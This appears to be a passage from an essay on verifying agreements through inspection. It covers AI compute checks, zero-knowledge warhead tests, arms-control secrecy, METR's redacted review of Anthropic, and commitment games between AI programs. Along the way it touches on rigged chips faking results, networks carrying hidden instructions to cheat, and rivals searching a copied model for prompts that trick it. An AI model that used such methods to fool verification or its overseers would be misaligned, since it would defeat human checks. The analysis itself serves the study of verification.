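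Repeating an AI computation takes fast chips that perhaps neither side can trust. Cankaya proposes that each side use a small trusted computer to give a fast chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed output, so that a rigged chip cannot fake a match.

The design does not need a vendor that both sides trust, but it relies heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras and inspections must ensure that no cable bypasses the monitoring devices and that nobody tampers with the isolated machines. Each side also needs a computer that it can trust, and securing the supply chain for one can take years.

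Cankaya assumes that cheats want to stay hidden, so random checks of past activity can deter them. This assumption fits a ban on secretly training a powerful model, which takes a long time and leaves many traces. It fits Fearon's gunslinger less well, because he doesn't mind if an inspector finds the evidence after he has fired.

Another weakness is that the computers' results might differ, either because of a fault or because a computer's owner wants to block an unwelcome finding. The inspector could also cause faults deliberately, since each one can leak a little information about the operator's data. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on faults and a set procedure for investigating them, but leaves the details open. If the parties still disagree after the investigation, someone has to settle the dispute, which is one of the guarantor's jobs.

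The design is still a working draft. Cankaya invites readers to find its flaws and calls the section on possible attacks under-developed. Most of the parts are already on sale, and the aim is to install the system in existing data centres within weeks or months. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

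### What nuclear inspectors can do without electronics

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem before AI developers did. If a state promises to dismantle a warhead, the inspector must confirm that the object is a real warhead without learning its design. One approach is to put an electronic barrier between the measurement and the inspector, so that the inspector sees only whether the object passed. But the state may fear that the barrier secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector may fear that the state has rigged it to pass a fake. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* adds that such barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify.

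*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a test that needs no barrier because the measurement never contains the secret. The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Neutrons pass through each item and leave bubbles in detectors behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with bubbles that form the "negative" of the reference warhead's image.

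Suppose that a detector would count R neutrons behind the reference warhead and T behind the test item. The host preloads it with N − R bubbles, where both sides know N. After the exposure, the total is

(N − R) + T,

which equals N if the two items match. With N at 5,000, as in one simulation, a detector that expects 1,200 neutrons starts with 3,800 bubbles. The inspector sees about 5,000 in every detector, a blank image that reveals nothing about the warhead's shape or materials. If somebody has removed material and 1,500 neutrons get through, the total is 5,300. Chance alone typically moves it by only about √5,000, or 71, so the difference stands out.

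The host could try to cheat by preloading one array to match the real warhead and another to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which array goes behind which item. The host then has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about 3 per cent over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe this as 95 per cent confidence.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that the method worked in an experiment with real neutrons and detectors that contained no electronics. The test showed whether two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Like Cankaya's fibre splitters, the detectors are simple enough that neither side has to trust a complicated chip.

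The method is less useful for AI systems, because a published hash already lets an inspector compare two networks without seeing their weights. It is harder to know what the approved network will do. Comparing a warhead with a real one can show that it is real, but a network can match the reference and still contain a hidden instruction to cheat if the reference contains it too.

The comparison would be more useful for chips, where the parties do want to know whether two secret objects are identical. But a neutron image is far too coarse to show a single altered transistor.

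The largest difference between warheads and neural networks is that networks can be copied freely. A state that dismantles a verified warhead has one fewer, and it needs scarce, detectable material to make another. If it deletes a verified network, it may still have an identical copy on a disk elsewhere, and inspectors could not discover that copy by examining the deleted network.

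## What a party risks by opening itself to inspection

Inspection is also dangerous for the party that allows it, because anyone who holds a network's weights can copy them. If the upstream state gives its neighbour the weights of its water network to inspect, the neighbour will still have them after the treaty ends. So even a party that intends to keep its word may refuse inspection.

### What a rival could do with the weights

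A rival with a copy of the network could use it without paying to develop one. It could also practise attacks on the copy. Suppose one request in ten million has wording that tricks the network into releasing too much water. A rival that can send one request a day would need about 27,000 years, on average, to find such wording, but with its own copy answering 1,000 requests a second, it would need less than three hours.

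The weights may also reveal how little their owner would settle for. In the territorial dispute used earlier to explain Fearon's argument, the first state prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and the second would concede up to 0.7 to avoid one. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on 0.6. But if the second state can read the first's negotiating network and find that limit, it will offer barely more than 0.5. The first state then gets about a tenth of the territory less than it would have at 0.6, which leaves it hardly better off than if it had gone to war.

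Zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware can hide a model's weights, but the inspector still gets answers to its questions. It may be able to use the same answers to verify the agreement and to plan an attack.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of revealing military secrets to inspectors has prevented many agreements between states. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can admit inspectors to show that it isn't cheating. However, an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

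In one model, a monitoring state bargains with a second state that could arm and that decides whether to admit inspectors. For a deal to work, inspection must catch cheating often enough to deter it without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal.

An invented example shows how these can conflict. The two states divide the same prize as in the case of Fearon's rising state. It is worth 1 each year and 10 in total, with next year again weighted at 0.9. War now is worth 5 to the monitoring state and 3 to the other. A year of secret arming lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. If it succeeds, war would be worth 8 to the newly armed state.

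Success would improve the arming state's prospects by 5, so a secret attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.25. Against this, the deal saves the 2 that war would destroy, and the monitoring state can offer all of it as a reward for compliance. The arming state loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and inspectors catch it, which happens with probability τ. It can therefore expect to lose

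0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2,

which is enough to deter it if τ is at least 0.56.

Now suppose that what the inspectors learn raises the monitoring state's value for war from 5 to W. The arming state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3) = 3.95. The deal can satisfy both states only if

1 + 0.9W + 3.95 ≤ 10,

where the 1 is this year's prize. So W can be at most about 5.6. If inspectors can't catch 56 per cent of attempts without also learning enough to push W above that, no deal is possible. If they learned nothing except whether the other state was cheating, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

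Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, but it had no weapons to hide when the United States invaded in 2003.

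Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They never agreed to limits on armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It worried about friends as well as enemies finding out, since France might then stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

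The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to inspect missile production. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections at any place and time, then realised that their own country could not accept them. They later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two states signed a treaty in 1987.

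These cases fit the theory, but Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were largely by what governments believed at the time. Soviet leaders came to think that inspections would do little more than embarrass their military. They may have believed this because they already wanted a treaty, in which case that belief doesn't explain why they signed one.

By this theory, a neural network is a particularly bad thing to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect the most trouble when what is being inspected is hard to separate from other secrets, and a network's weights mix its intentions, skills and weaknesses together. The program that controls the sluice gates is more like a warship, because a rival can check it without learning much else.

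A party can avoid the risks of inspection by making promises that others can check by watching what it does. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such promises, including promises never to take certain actions. But the other side may discover a breach only after it has happened, which is too late if the breach is a surprise attack, as in Fearon's example of the gunslingers.

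### Anthropic's redactions

Secrecy can limit an inspection even when the inspector is not a rival. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive private data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

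METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

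Outsiders can't check these judgements. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival developer deciding whether to slow down in return for similar restraint from Anthropic would therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The review was voluntary and not part of an agreement between rivals, but it still needed a trusted third party.

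### Disclosing only to those who disclose

A party might accept inspection if it knew the other side would open up too and would not exploit what it saw. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, propose making this a binding condition. Each party's program discloses its secrets and carries out the deal only if the other's program will do the same. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes the other party.

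In the main example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and Country 2 goes to war if the offer is too low. Country 2's army may be strong or weak. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and an inspector who assesses the army will see where it is.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 1 believes there is a 20 per cent chance that Country 2 is strong. A strong Country 2 will accept no less than 0.6, and a weak one no less than 0.2. If Country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak and gets 0.2 from a war when Country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.68. So it offers 0.2 and accepts a 20 per cent chance of war.

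A strong Country 2 could prevent the war by letting Country 1 inspect its army. But the inspection would also reveal the army's weak point, and Country 1 could then make a sneak attack there, gaining 0.1 while Country 2 lost 0.15. (Without an inspection, Country 1 would not risk this, because it would lose 0.2 if it attacked the wrong place.) Country 2 would end up with 0.45, less than the 0.6 it can expect from war, so it refuses the inspection.

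Under a conditional deal, Country 2 opens its army to inspection only if Country 1's program is committed to leaving the weak point alone and giving Country 2 a share of 0.65 if its army is strong or 0.22 if it is weak. Everyone then does better than without an inspection.

| | Strong Country 2 | Weak Country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.60, through war | 0.20 | 0.68 |
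| Inspection with no promise | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Conditional deal | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games of this kind. An outcome can be stable if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to bring it about once they know each other's secrets. Each player, knowing only its own secret, must also expect at least as much from the outcome as it could get if the others hid their secrets from it and tried to minimize its payoff. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that no player could gain by lying about its secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need this condition because their players can prove what they disclose.

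DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulating program so that it discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which keeps two such programs from waiting for each other. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

The theorem avoids much of the difficulty of inspection by assuming that players can withhold a secret but can't disclose a false one, and that the program a player submits will govern what it does. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a party that shares its source code may reveal its secrets before the other side has disclosed anything. They suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or putting copies of both AIs in a sealed box where they can inspect each other. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything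 that the other side's program had refused to disclose. The parties wouldn't need a mediator, but both would have to trust the box's hardware.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that the parties' commitment methods may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves doubt that separately trained neural networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

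A promise not to exploit a secret also has to last as long as the secret is useful. If Country 1's program binds it for only a year and Country 2 can't fix its weak point in that time, Country 1 can attack in the second year. A box that showed Country 1 only whether Country 2's army was strong or weak would avoid this problem, much as the missile sensor protected other designs.

### Credible threats

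Inspection can make a party's threats as believable as its promises. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out that the conditional commitments that solve the Prisoner's Dilemma can also support precise threats.

Suppose one party demands 3 from another and threatens to do damage that would leave the target 10 worse off and the threatener 1 worse off. If the target refuses, the threatener has no reason to carry out the threat, so the target can safely ignore it. But if the target can read the threatener's program and see that it is certain to strike if refused, the target does better to give in.

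Courts provide some protection against credible threats. They enforce contracts to deliver goods, but according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, the law typically doesn't let a threatener ask to be locked up if it fails to carry out a threat. Mutual inspection lacks this restriction, so it could make threats credible as well as promises to deliver goods.

The target can respond by binding itself never to pay. A threatener that reads this commitment before making its own will see that it would lose 1 and gain nothing from the threat. But some threateners may commit first, or not look, and strike anyway. If a target that pays is threatened every time, and one that refuses is threatened only by the share b of threateners that ignore its policy, the target loses 3 by paying and 10b on average by refusing. Refusing is therefore better as long as fewer than 30 per cent of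 threateners ignore the policy.

The parties can't forbid all threats, because a program that defects against defectors is itself making a threat, and Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment is often essential to cooperation. A program that refuses to reward extortion therefore needs to distinguish extortion from fair punishment, and the two sides may disagree about which is which.

### Incompatible demands

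The worst outcome is for both sides to bind themselves before either has read the other's program. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash.

Suppose each party can commit to attack unless the other gives up a prize worth 1. If neither commits, they share the prize and get 0.5 each. If only one commits, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both commit, each loses 4.5. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits 10 per cent of the time and gets 0.45 on average, and both commit in one game in a hundred.

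The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests a more careful commitment to attack only if the other party refuses a particular split of the prize. If both choose an even split, each gets 0.5, which is better than 0.45. But if one party commits to a 52:48 split in its own favour and the other to an even split, they still attack each other. The agenda acknowledges that the method is brittle and suggests committing instead to a bargaining procedure with offers and counter-offers.

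*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) looks for joint commitments that leave all players better off however they would have played the original game. The parties don't have to agree on what would have happened without the commitment, but they must commit together before any of them commits alone. A party acting alone could adopt what the agenda calls a surrogate goal, committing to treat some harmless loss as if it mattered. If threateners believe this and find the harmless loss slightly easier to threaten, they will target it, and a threat that is carried out will do no real damage. Threateners may be hard to convince, since advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify.

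The agenda gives reasons to think transparency could reduce or increase the danger. A country that watches its rival closely may notice it building a doomsday device and respond in time. But a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Each argument is right at a different stage. Inspecting programs while their owners can still change them should help prevent a clash. If inspectors see only finished programs that nobody can revoke, each side has a reason to finish first.

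Dafoe and colleagues are hopeful overall. They argue that improvements in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out, because each side can deter the other, while improvements in cooperation add up. Their example is nuclear weapons. Leaders who have them have been much more careful with each other, so the weapons have not led to more destruction. The example is less reassuring about programs bound to carry out their threats, because such programs, unlike those leaders, cannot back down.

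Their suggestion that commitments requiring everyone's consent may favour cooperation is more convincing. Both states on the river would have to agree to a jointly built gate program, and neither would accept one designed to threaten it unless it was already under pressure. If one state can bind a program by itself, the other has no such chance to refuse.

### When one side reads better than the other

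The argument that coercive abilities cancel out applies only if both sides have them. Suppose the stronger party's inspection catches 90 per cent of cheats and the weaker party's catches 10 per cent, with no false alarms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, keeping the deal is worth 2, while cheating is worth 0.3 on average to the weaker party and 2.7 to the stronger. The weaker party can work out that the stronger would gain by cheating, so the deal fails, as it does when one player is completely opaque. Both parties lose as a result.

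Exchanging weights on equal terms doesn't help much, because the stronger party may find weaknesses in the other's network that even the owner didn't know about, while the weaker party learns little in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't cover this case, because in their model every player fully understands any disclosure it receives.

One side may also start with more to hide. During the Cold War, the United States believed its open society put it at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could already learn a good deal about it without inspections. The United States therefore pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

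A stronger party that wants a deal can act through a program simple enough for the weaker party to understand, and supply a proof that the weaker party can check. But a stronger state could also write the gate program's specification with the flaw that allows negative requests, expecting its neighbour to miss it.

The weaker party could ask someone with better tools to inspect on its behalf. Coe and Vaynman discuss a third-party monitor that would see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to be impartial and not to share what it saw with their rivals. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep what they saw confidential.
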